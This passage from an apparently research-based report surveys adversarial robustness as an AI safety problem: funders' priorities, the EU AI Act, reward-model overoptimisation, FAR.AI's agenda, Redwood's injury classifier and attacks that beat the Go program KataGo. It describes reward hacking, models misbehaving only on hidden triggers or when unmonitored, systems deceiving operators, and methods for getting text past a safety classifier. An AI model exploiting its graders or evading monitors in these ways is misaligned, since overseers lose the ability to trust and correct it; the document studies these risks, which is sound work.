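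| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | 87,829 | Open Philanthropy |

The $2,351 contract reimbursed Steinhardt and three others for the technology costs of studying robustness to what Open Philanthropy called "unforeseen adversaries". It was the smallest award and the only one whose notice specifies attacks that the defender has not anticipated, a subject that *Unsolved Problems* singled out as neglected.

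Several recipients, including Madry, Kolter, Hein, Wagner and Brendel, developed the defences, tests and attacks described in the previous section. But the funder knew about the case for wider threat models. Catherine Olsson, who investigated at least eight of the fifteen awards, had co-written the proposal for the contest in which classifiers must tell birds from bicycles under unrestricted attack.

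The notices are a few sentences long and state as fact that robustness would make advanced AI safer, without explaining how. Five describe the work as "early-career" research and another describes support for a postdoctoral researcher, so the funder was partly investing in people, who might go on to work on other safety problems.

Two related grants fall outside the total. Steinhardt received $1,111,000 in December 2019 for students to work on robustness and several other topics, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley*. The Berryville Institute, which studies the security of machine learning, received $150,000 for work that included a taxonomy of known attacks, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berryville Institute of Machine Learning*. Even with these, the sum is small by the funder's later standards. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a single grant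 of $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control. That is almost six times the total for all fifteen awards.

### What funders asked for in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 the same funder expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research within five months. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) divided the field into 21 areas and put a group called "adversarial machine learning" first. The funder marked eight areas as favourites, and four of them were in this group. In the group's projects, a blue team tries to make a language model, or a system built around one, follow a safety rule very reliably, and a red team looks for cases where it doesn't. None of the 21 areas is about image classifiers or small changes to inputs.

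One of the four is about jailbreaks, which interested Open Philanthropy mainly as evidence about alignment, because if users can still get a model to do something its developers have plainly tried to forbid, the developers haven't yet learned how to make it follow a rule reliably. In its detailed guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), the funder said it cared more about inputs that trigger bad behaviour by accident than about deliberate attacks, and more about safety than security.

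It also sought *competent* violations, in which a model pursues a forbidden goal effectively over several steps. It described failures caused by confusion as likely to fade as models became more capable. By this standard, a classifier mistaking a panda for a gibbon is of little interest.

The guide treats adversarial training mainly as something to replace. Open Philanthropy wrote that, when applied to language models, it generalises poorly and makes them less capable overall. One of the alternatives it hoped to develop was *latent adversarial training*, which searches for harmful changes to the numbers inside a network instead of changes to its input. The usual version searches only within a small distance of the internal values that known inputs produce. It therefore keeps the size limit from the image work, and an objection to that limit still applies, because the inputs that cause rare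 but serious misbehaviour may be the ones that produce internal values far from any produced by the training data.

*Control evaluations*, which are also popular, treat the AI system itself as the attacker. The red team decides how the AI will behave and tries to use it for sabotage, while the blue team tries to get useful work out of it and prevent the sabotage. The rules usually make defence easier than in prompt injection. The blue team only has to catch the red team before the sabotage is complete, so it doesn't have to stop every attempt at the start.

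Later awards funded work closer to ordinary security. The University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant* announces funding from Coefficient Giving to protect language models against prompts that bypass their safeguards, and mentions latent adversarial training as a promising approach. DARPA, the US military's research agency, also funds work on prompt injections and jailbreaks. According to TRAILS, a research institute at the University of Maryland, a $1.8 million DARPA project covers both adversarial robustness and how language models generalise.

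Other funders have put less emphasis on attackers. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) sets out a research agenda organised around misalignment. It treats adversarial situations mostly as one of the conditions under which good behaviour should hold up, along with distribution shift and long interactions. Several of its questions are still adversarial, though not labelled that way, such as those about models that behave differently when they detect monitoring, or about tests that stay valid when someone optimises against them. Schmidt Sciences invited proposals, due by May 2026, for grants of up to $5 million.

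The AI company Thinking Machines Lab uses the language of attack and defence for yet another problem, the harm a capable model can do to other people's software even when the model makes no mistake. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in computing credits for research on models whose parameters are public. The first research direction it suggests is to improve models' ability to defend computer systems more than their ability to break into them.

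### Adversarial examples in European law

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, explicitly mentions adversarial examples. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. The security measures should address adversarial examples, data and model poisoning, and breaches of confidentiality. The article defines adversarial examples much as OpenAI's 2017 post did, with no limit on the size of the change to the input.

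The Act uses "robustness" differently from machine learning researchers. In Article 15, robustness means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, while adversarial examples come under cybersecurity. The Act therefore separates two subjects that *Unsolved Problems* had put under one heading.

The EU AI Act's reach is also limited. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the Act turns some general ethical principles into binding requirements for high-risk systems. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, but not ordinary spam filters. A separate article of the Act requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models.

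Article 15 sets no minimum robust accuracy and requires only measures that suit the circumstances and the risks. A company can't use a leaderboard score to show compliance unless the leaderboard's attacker resembles one that its system will face. The requirement was not due to apply before August 2026, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended the Act, so Article 15 can't explain much of the earlier research.

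### What the security framing changed

The effect on vocabulary is the easiest to demonstrate. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described an adversarial relationship between an agent and its reward but did not specify what the agent could know or do. In 2025, Open Philanthropy required applicants who wanted to study hidden triggers in language models to assume a white-box attacker, and it required methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge to withstand one. These requirements specify threat models in the security sense, even though Open Philanthropy's chief worry in the document was AI systems that develop bad goals on their own. By December 2025, the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) was listing "AI safety and security" among the funder's focus areas.

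The safety framing also brought in money, since the awards came from a programme on advanced AI and most of the notices give safety as the purpose. It is harder to say whether the money produced research that would not have happened otherwise. The many papers that Biggio and Roli described came well before the first dated grant, and so did Madry and colleagues' training method. Researchers can also get funding for this kind of work without mentioning advanced AI. From August 2025, the US National Science Foundation is funding three years of theoretical research on adversarial training at Michigan State University. The foundation lists the $180,000 award, *Statistical Understanding of Adversarial Training in Neural Networks*, under artificial intelligence and machine learning theory.

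Changes of topic are even harder to attribute. Hendrycks and colleagues asked for work beyond small changes in 2021, and the main funder's 2025 call included no topics on small changes to images. But companies released chatbots to the public in those four years, and jailbreaks gave researchers a visible new problem that would have attracted them without any agenda. RobustBench has also had no new entries since 2024, the year three-year grants from 2021 ran out. The grants may have kept the work going, or researchers may just have become more interested in language models by then. Nobody seems to have tried to separate the two explanations.

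In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, the AI Security Institute, a change that had little to do with adversarial examples. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes including fraud, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change. It had already been testing jailbreaks, and in May 2024 it reported that every language model it had tested was highly vulnerable to simple ones. In July 2025, after the name change, it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

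## Why would robustness matter for alignment when there is no human attacker?

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Paul Christiano, who worked with Goodfellow on the birds-and-bicycles contest, argued that every alignment problem is also a security problem and vice versa, a view he said he had largely absorbed from Goodfellow. He gave two reasons. First, a system that works in the real world needs its code, hardware and rewards to stay intact when someone tries to tamper with them. Second, if a serious failure could arise naturally in an advanced system, an adversary will probably engineer it first.

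The point about tampering supports only part of the claim. If an attacker can rewrite a system's rewards, the system will stop pursuing what its designers intended, so that security problem is also an alignment problem. But extracting patients' records from a hospital's model does not change the model's objective.

The argument depends more on the point about engineered failures, which fits the history of image classifiers. An attacker who follows the gradient needs only one step to find an error that random noise would almost never reveal. Still, people who replied to Christiano described failures that an attacker would struggle to engineer. For example, a model might misbehave only when its input contains a certain password, which outsiders cannot guess but the model can recognise. Christiano's reasoning also assumes that AI improves slowly enough for outsiders to find a weakness before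 the system itself can use it. And some alignment problems, such as finding out in detail what people value, have no obvious counterpart in computer security. Christiano answered that a gap between a system's values and its users' would most likely cause trouble in a situation that somebody had deliberately set up to exploit it. Alignment and security problems overlap heavily, then, but they don't look identical.

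Quintin Pope, another writer on alignment, has objected to the security comparison more broadly. He argues that security engineers face opponents who study a defence and adapt to it, while the mathematics of training involves no such opponent. Developers therefore mainly need reliability, and they face an opponent only if they have already built a misaligned system. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a forum post, argues instead that anything exposed to much more powerful optimisers has to be secure as well as useful, because otherwise those optimisers will exploit it for their own goals.

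Pope is right under the strict definition, since an adversarial example must be designed by someone to cause a failure, and a training algorithm has no intent. But the safety question is whether training finds the same kinds of errors that an attacker would, and researchers can measure that.

### Training as a search for the grader's mistakes

The standard case is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of outputs from a language model and say which they prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict these preferences, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

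The simplest way to use a reward model involves no further training. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a reward model is right about 9,999 outputs in 10,000 but gives the remaining one a higher mark than any honest answer could get. On a random sample of outputs its accuracy is 99.99%, and a test on a few hundred of them would probably find nothing wrong. If the developer picks the best of 10,000 candidates, the chance that at least one of them is such an error is

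$$1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\Big)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

Whenever such a candidate is present, it is selected. The chance that at least one is present is only 1% with 100 candidates, but over 99% with 50,000. The arithmetic is the same as in the test-set attack, but here the developer submits the inputs, while trying to get a good answer.

Reinforcement learning can reach such errors with fewer samples, because it makes outputs that scored well more likely in later samples. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and an untrained model produces them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature. If only the third output has this feature, and has it in full, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the least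 acceptable output scores highest.

After training, the model produces output $z$ with a probability proportional to $\pi_0(z)\,e^{r(z)/\lambda}$, where $\pi_0(z)$ is the original probability, $r(z)$ is the score, and a smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation. Working this out for two values of $\lambda$ gives:

| Optimisation | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Average score | Average true acceptability |
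|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Mild ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Strong ($\lambda = 0.02$) | 14% | under 0.01% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild optimisation helps because the reward model scores the two common outputs correctly. But strong optimisation gives worse results than no training, even though the reward model's score keeps rising.

### How much optimisation a reward model can take

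Real reward models behave in much the same way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge every output would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. When they optimised a language model against one of these smaller models, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

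To measure the amount of optimisation they used the *KL divergence*, which describes how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original model's:

$$K = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_0(y)$ are the probabilities that the trained and the original model give to output $y$. A model that always produces an output which used to appear once in 10,000 times has moved by $\log 10{,}000$, or about 9.2. Best-of-n sampling moves it by about $\log n - 1$. With $d=\sqrt{K}$, the gold score under best-of-n sampling followed

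$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The formula puts the peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and a return to the starting level at twice that distance. Gao and his co-authors chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted those for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve but moved much further from the original model for the same gain.

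Plain noise in the reward model would not produce this decline. If the model's score were the true value plus independent, well-behaved noise, some of each apparent gain would be false, but the true value would never fall. As Gao and colleagues pointed out, a fall means that the errors have some other pattern. They might be rare and very large, like the one in 10,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak gold score and reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A penalty on the KL divergence, a common safeguard, had only the same effect as stopping training early, although this result may depend on the experiment's settings. More reassuringly, a larger language model gained less from the optimisation but exploited the reward model no more than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked after almost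 the same amount of movement.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how much the number of comparisons matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and lets the model move by $K$, the true gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

They proved that this form holds in a simplified model, then tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The form accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

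Because a logarithm grows very slowly, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take about $10^{12}$ comparisons, enough to make $\log M$ four times as large. The rule also limits how hard a developer can safely optimise, because letting $K$ grow faster than $\log M$ risks overoptimisation. For best-of-n sampling, the number of candidates should therefore grow at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. Intuitively, a thousand comparisons provide little information about an output that turns up once in a million.

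All these experiments use a second model in place of human judges, so the gold score is only as good as that model. Where people did the judging, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that exploited reward models have favoured repetitive, long-winded or stylistically exaggerated text. Models can therefore learn to exploit a grader's errors without any attacker, though most of the known examples are more annoying than dangerous.

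### FAR.AI's agenda

FAR.AI built a research programme on this problem. Its agenda, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), starts from the observation that most plans for aligning a powerful AI system (the "main system") rely on other AI systems ("helpers") to train or check it. Helpers include reward models and tools that inspect the finished system for signs of bad intentions. If the main system can exploit a helper, the plan fails, even if the helper is well aligned.

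The agenda compares five kinds of plan by asking how able the main system would be to exploit the helper and how much it would gain by doing so. The ratings are the judgement of FAR.AI's researchers:

| Plan | Ability to exploit helper | Incentive to exploit helper | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
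| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

*Scalable oversight* methods use AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone, for instance by having two AI systems debate in front of a human. Scalable oversight gets the same high rating as a plain reward model because the main system is still rewarded for output the overseer approves. These methods are designed to keep a human judge from being fooled, but they do not protect against outputs that fool both the human and the AI overseer.

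*Imitation learning* trains a system to copy human examples. This gives the system little to exploit, but its performance tends to level off at about human level. *Iterated distillation and amplification*, one of Christiano's proposals, tries to get past that limit. A model trained by imitation splits hard questions into parts for copies of itself to answer, developers train a new model to imitate the combined answers, and the process repeats. The model has no reason to ask its copies questions that will make them fail, but it would be well placed to do so because it shares their weaknesses, and one bad answer could spoil everything built on it.

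Auditing tools are safer because they don't directly shape the system's training, but FAR.AI warned that they can still influence it indirectly. If a very expensive system fails one check, the company will probably adjust the training and try again rather than discard the system, and every retry is another chance to pass by luck. If a check wrongly passes a bad system 5% of the time, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 independent attempts is about 64%.

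How worrying all this is depends on whether helpers will still be exploitable when it matters. The agenda gives odds for when adversarial robustness will be solved relative to *transformative AI*, which usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did:

- Before transformative AI: 20%
- After transformative AI: 45%
- Never: 35%

FAR.AI gave "before" low odds because a decade of work had brought only modest progress, and its own success in beating superhuman Go programs made it doubt that more capable systems would automatically be robust. It gave "after" the highest odds because vulnerable AI systems would by then run much of the economy, so there would be far more money to fix them, and AI could help with the research. Cryptography took a similar course. Codebreakers kept up with codemakers for decades, and the Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken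 in 1999, but its successor from 2001 still appears secure. The case for "never" is that whatever improves defences also improves attacks. Human intelligence also hasn't made people immune to manipulation, for example by cults.

Together, these numbers give an 80% chance that helpers will still be exploitable when developers train the first transformative system. They are opinions, not calculated estimates. They are also based on an undemanding definition, under which robustness counts as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even though many smaller attacks could still succeed. One reader objected that an exploitable AI that had taken over the world would satisfy this definition, since nobody would be left to exploit it.

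FAR.AI concluded that improving robustness was worthwhile, but that many people were already trying, with limited success. It was more enthusiastic about "fault-tolerant alignment", methods that still work when the helpers are exploitable.

### Does poor robustness only cost more labels?

In the online discussion of the agenda, one commenter disputed that RLHF needs a robust reward model at all. If the language model learns to exploit an error in the reward model, people who are still comparing outputs will notice and mark those outputs down, and the next version of the reward model will score them correctly. The reward model therefore only has to be right about the outputs that the language model currently produces, and people can keep updating it as those change. Poor robustness then means that developers need more human labels, which AI researchers call lower *sample efficiency*. The commenter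 expected the number of labels to stay manageable, because larger models seem to learn more from each label and companies have a strong commercial reason to keep improving.

One of the agenda's authors largely accepted this for ordinary RLHF. At worst, he thought, the process would never settle and the model would jump from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous. He disagreed about how many labels the process would need. Suppose a reward model has 50 kinds of error, each of which can appear in 1,000 different wordings. It needs only 50 labels if each one teaches it to recognise a whole kind of error, but 50,000 if each corrects a single wording, and the number of wordings grows exponentially with the length of the output. He argued that adversarial training had shown how persistent this problem can be, since networks trained on many attacks remained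 vulnerable to new ones.

The results of Aouad and his co-authors seem to support him, because they show that extra comparisons allow very little extra safe optimisation. But their theorem assumes that the developer chooses which outputs to compare without knowing anything about their quality, and in their experiments all the comparisons came from the original model. The commenter had in mind people who label each new version's outputs, so that they can focus on where the errors are. That procedure, which the theorem does not cover, could be far more efficient. The 2026 work does establish that a developer who collects comparisons once and then optimises hard will run into trouble, and that collecting a larger batch beforehand is a poor remedy.

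The commenter also suggested that direct preference optimisation might remove the problem, since it trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The author suspected that the errors would remain in implicit form. Later evidence supports the author's view. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds overoptimisation in RLHF, direct preference optimisation and best-of-n selection, and reports that the decline can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

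Both sides recognised that the labelling argument works only if people can tell a bad output from a good one. Developers turn to scalable oversight when people can't, and in those cases nobody can reliably supply the corrections. One could train the overseer to say "I don't know" about anything suspicious and pass it on for closer study. That would be easier than always being right, although detecting adversarial inputs has also proved difficult.

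They also disagreed about whether exploiting a reward model does any lasting harm. The commenter thought it was a mundane failure that would show up early, lower a product's quality and get fixed. The author worried that rewarding bad behaviour even for a while could strengthen some part of the language model that works against its developers, and that later corrections might teach that part to hide. As a precaution, he proposed returning the language model to its earlier state after each round and retraining it with the corrected reward model, so that it never keeps anything it learned from an error. The extra time this takes would also be a measure of the burden of poor robustness.

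Some later research supports the author's worry. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) cites two papers from 2025 which report that models trained to cheat on tasks go on to misbehave in other ways. In one of them, the tasks were harmless. It is unclear how far this extends to a model that has only learned to write too much, but "useless, not dangerous" now looks too confident as a general rule.

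### When one failure is too many

Alignment would still be unsolved even if developers could judge an AI system's actions perfectly. Daniel Ziegler, then at Redwood Research, explained why to the podcast host Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, dividing alignment into two halves, a division he credited to Christiano. The first half is judging whether a system's actions are good, which is hard if, say, the system runs a large company and its directors can't tell a good decision from a bad one. The second is getting the system to act well when nobody is judging each action. A reliable judgement may take many people or a lot of computing, which is practical during training but not for every action afterwards. If the system has enough power, one wrong action at that stage could do permanent damage.

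Ordinary testing gives little assurance about rare failures. In a post on adversarial training, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger worked out how little. Suppose a system has behaved acceptably in all $n$ test cases, it will face $m$ more of the same kind in use, and before the tests every failure rate seemed equally likely. The probability of at least one unacceptable action in use is then

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

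After a million tests without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next million uses is still about 50%. To reduce it to 1%, the developer would have to run about a hundred times as many tests as the system will have uses.

The formula also assumes that the test cases are like the real ones, but a system with bad intentions could behave well until it receives an input that its developers could not have put in a test. Hubinger repeated Christiano's example of such an input, the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factorised at the time. A system can check proposed factors instantly, but no tester could produce them. Hubinger added the example of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody then knew whether such a proof existed, although a tester could show that RSA-2048 has factors.

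Christiano thought this difficulty was one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with current methods might be impossible. In early 2018 he discussed three ways to address it. He aimed to prevent only what he called malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively bad, and not honest mistakes. He also assumed that the developers would have an overseer that was considerably smarter than the system in training and could recognise a malign failure when shown one.

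*Adversarial training* would work as it does for images, except that developers would search for inputs that cause a catastrophe, with no limit on how much an input can be changed. But each failure may be harder to find than the last. If the $N$th takes $2^N$ seconds to find, the tenth takes 17 minutes and the thirtieth takes 34 years. The model will also face more situations in the world than any search can cover.

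*Verification* means proving that no bad input exists. Certified defences do this for image classifiers, but only for a property that is simple to state. Nobody knows how to write "never does anything catastrophic" as a formula. Christiano suggested proving that the fast system never violates a standard set by a slow but trustworthy model of the overseer.

*Transparency* means looking inside the network to see how it reaches its decisions. Christiano was relatively hopeful about this for malign failures. He argued that training makes a network intelligent only in the parts that do something during training, so a system that is going to misuse its intelligence must already be running the relevant reasoning on ordinary training data, where researchers might spot it. But he warned against training away whatever they find, because after many rounds the remaining failures could be the ones researchers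 can't understand.

### Describing a situation instead of producing it

Hubinger, working at OpenAI with Christiano as his mentor, developed a version of adversarial training meant to cope with inputs that no tester can produce. In *relaxed adversarial training* the adversary only has to describe a class of situations, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". Training then penalises the system by

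$$P(x \text{ fits the description}) \times P(\text{the system acts unacceptably on } x \mid x \text{ fits the description})$$

where $x$ is an input the system might meet in use. If a situation occurs once in a million inputs and the system would misbehave in half of those cases, the penalty is 0.0000005. Including the first probability stops the adversary from winning with absurd situations that will never happen. As in Christiano's scheme, honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing useful, which at least makes a perfect record conceivable.

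Someone has to estimate these probabilities without the actual inputs. Hubinger proposed using an amplified version of the system, in which many copies work together to work out how a single copy would behave. The copies would have to examine that single copy's internal workings, so the proposal depends on much better transparency tools than existed then.

A reader objected that the penalty, like a reward model's output, is a score from a learned judge, so training against it may produce a system that merely looks acceptable to that judge. Hubinger agreed this was one of the main concerns. He hoped the judge only had to work until the system was safely on course, before it had become deceptive. In that case, developers would face accidental errors rather than deliberate tricks. But the work on overoptimisation shows that accidental errors can be enough to spoil a result.

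### Redwood's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tried the unrelaxed version of adversarial training on a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model continued three sentences of fan fiction with a fourth. A sentence counted as a catastrophe if a character suffered a new injury or an existing injury got worse. A second model, the classifier, rejected any sentence that seemed to describe this, and the language model kept generating sentences until one passed. The aim was to make failures extremely rare on any text, however an attacker wrote it.

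The researchers first trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets. Then they attacked it in three ways and trained new classifiers on the results:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, watching the classifier's score as they typed.
- GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased earlier successes to give 12,514 more.
- Contractors rewrote injurious snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and listed replacements that would lower the score. This gave another 4,904.

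The tool is a text version of the gradient attacks on images, with a person checking that the edited text still includes the injury. One contractor found an example every 20 minutes with the tool, but only one in three and a half hours without it.

The baseline classifier already worked very well on ordinary stories. Without a filter, 2.4% of the sentences were injurious, and filtering with it reduced this to about 0.003%. This meant rejecting more than half of the sentences the language model proposed, but readers hardly noticed any loss of quality. The final classifier, after adversarial training, had a rate of about 0.002%, which was not a measurable improvement because each classifier missed only two of the 2,447 injurious snippets in the test.

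The baseline classifier failed about once in 30,000 ordinary sentences, but a contractor with the tool needed only 13 minutes on average to get an injury past it. Three rounds of adversarial training, using nearly 19,000 adversarial examples, raised that to 26 minutes. This is some evidence on the dispute about labels, although the classifier was small, with about 300 million parameters, and Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to learn more from each example.

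The researchers later said that their first public account had been too positive in tone and that they had fallen well short of their aim. After about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool, one of them produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the final classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.1%. They also found that the classifier had barely learned from the hardest examples. Without the very cautious threshold, it classified more than 99% of a fresh set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, though most were not.

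They saw several mistakes of their own, so they did not take this as proof that adversarial training fails. The contractors had an incentive to write borderline cases, such as an indirect hint that someone had died the day before, so few of the training examples were blatant. The team had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. The classifier might also have learned to recognise the style of the attacks instead of the injuries.

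Their most important criticism was that a classifier could fail at the task simply because it didn't understand a sentence. A larger model would fix that without teaching anyone about alignment. They were worried about catastrophes that take skill, such as a system hacking the computers it runs on and deceiving its operators. A system that can do such things should also be able to recognise them and refrain. They recommended studying failures that only a competent model could produce, and Open Philanthropy asked for the same thing in its 2025 call for proposals.

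Redwood planned to continue with simpler tasks that a computer could check, but it has since largely dropped adversarial training. It now studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy even after training.

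## Do more capable AI systems become robust on their own?

Redwood's researchers expected a larger classifier to stop making the mistakes that came from misunderstanding a sentence. Many people in AI safety have hoped more broadly that adversarial examples are a symptom of weak models. If a faint change to a photograph of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon, the classifier presumably never learned what a panda looks like. A system that understood the world as well as a person does might be no easier to fool than a person.

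If AI systems become robust as they become more capable, developers would need to do little work on robustness itself. Reward models and other helper models would be hard to exploit by the time anyone relied on them to supervise a dangerous system. If greater capability doesn't bring robustness, someone would have to work separately on either robustness or alignment methods that don't depend on it.

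FAR.AI's agenda, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, takes seriously the possibility that more capable AI systems will become robust on their own. Greater capability often helps. For example, image classifiers are more robust when they first train on large general datasets. Current systems also have glaring gaps and may offer only "a facsimile of intelligence". If so, the problem could disappear once AI is truly intelligent, but such AI would also be a long way off. The argument is therefore less reassuring for people who expect transformative AI soon.

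### A superhuman Go program that lost to a weak one

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo is the strongest Go program available to the public. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

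Researchers had several reasons to expect the Go program KataGo to be robust. It plays far better than any human, whereas the language models of the time were below human level at many tasks. Go is also a contest, so playing well and resisting an opponent are the same goal. KataGo learns by playing against itself, which resembles adversarial training, and in theory an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo also searches through possible continuations before each move, which can correct its neural network's errors.

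The attacker in their threat model can only make legal moves. He can run KataGo's network on any position but can't see its parameters, and KataGo doesn't change while he prepares. Wang and colleagues started with a randomly initialised network and trained it against frozen copies of KataGo, first an early, weak version and then stronger ones. This adversary learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

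The first adversary won on a technicality by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games, and training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

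The researchers repeated the attack on the patched program and found a much deeper weakness. Training the second adversary took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo. In those games KataGo searched 4,096 positions before each move, which is enough for it to play much better than the best humans. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's network badly misjudges whether such a ring is safe. For most of the game it typically put KataGo's chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

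The adversary is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals, but human amateurs can beat it. This is how Wang and colleagues knew that they had found a weakness in KataGo and not just trained a better program. It also means that ranking players by ordinary strength does little to predict who wins these games.

KataGo lost less often when it searched more, but the adversary still won most games. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo searched a million positions per move, and 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end home equipment.

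Other programs had the same weakness. Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although it was choosing its moves as if both were KataGo. After studying the adversary's games, Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the trick on several more programs. The 14% figure therefore applies only to discovering the weakness, which takes almost no effort to use afterwards.

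KataGo's developer offered an explanation in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the later research. Rings seldom arise when KataGo plays itself, so it has little data about them. They also come in an enormous number of varieties, which differ in size, in what is inside the ring and in which other groups are racing to capture it. KataGo's learning from ordinary fights between large groups doesn't carry over to rings well enough. This leaves many separate flaws, and an adversary needs to find only one of them to win.

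### Three attempts to defend Go programs

A beginner can learn to avoid the ring attack from a short explanation, so a superhuman program ought to be able to learn to avoid it too. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The goal was a program that would not make blunders a human would avoid, and that nobody could beat reliably by training an adversary with little compute.

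KataGo's developer had already begun the first defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, started from positions in which a ring attack was under way. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suspected that the convolutional design caused the problem.

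Both kinds of adversarial training stopped the original attack. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defence | Attack | Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
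| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | The same new ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The new ring attack on the nine-round program took less than 5% of that program's training compute, but it almost stopped working when the program searched more deeply. The adversary from the last round worked better against deep search but required 26% of the program's training compute. But none of the defences made the program safe, and a human expert could carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

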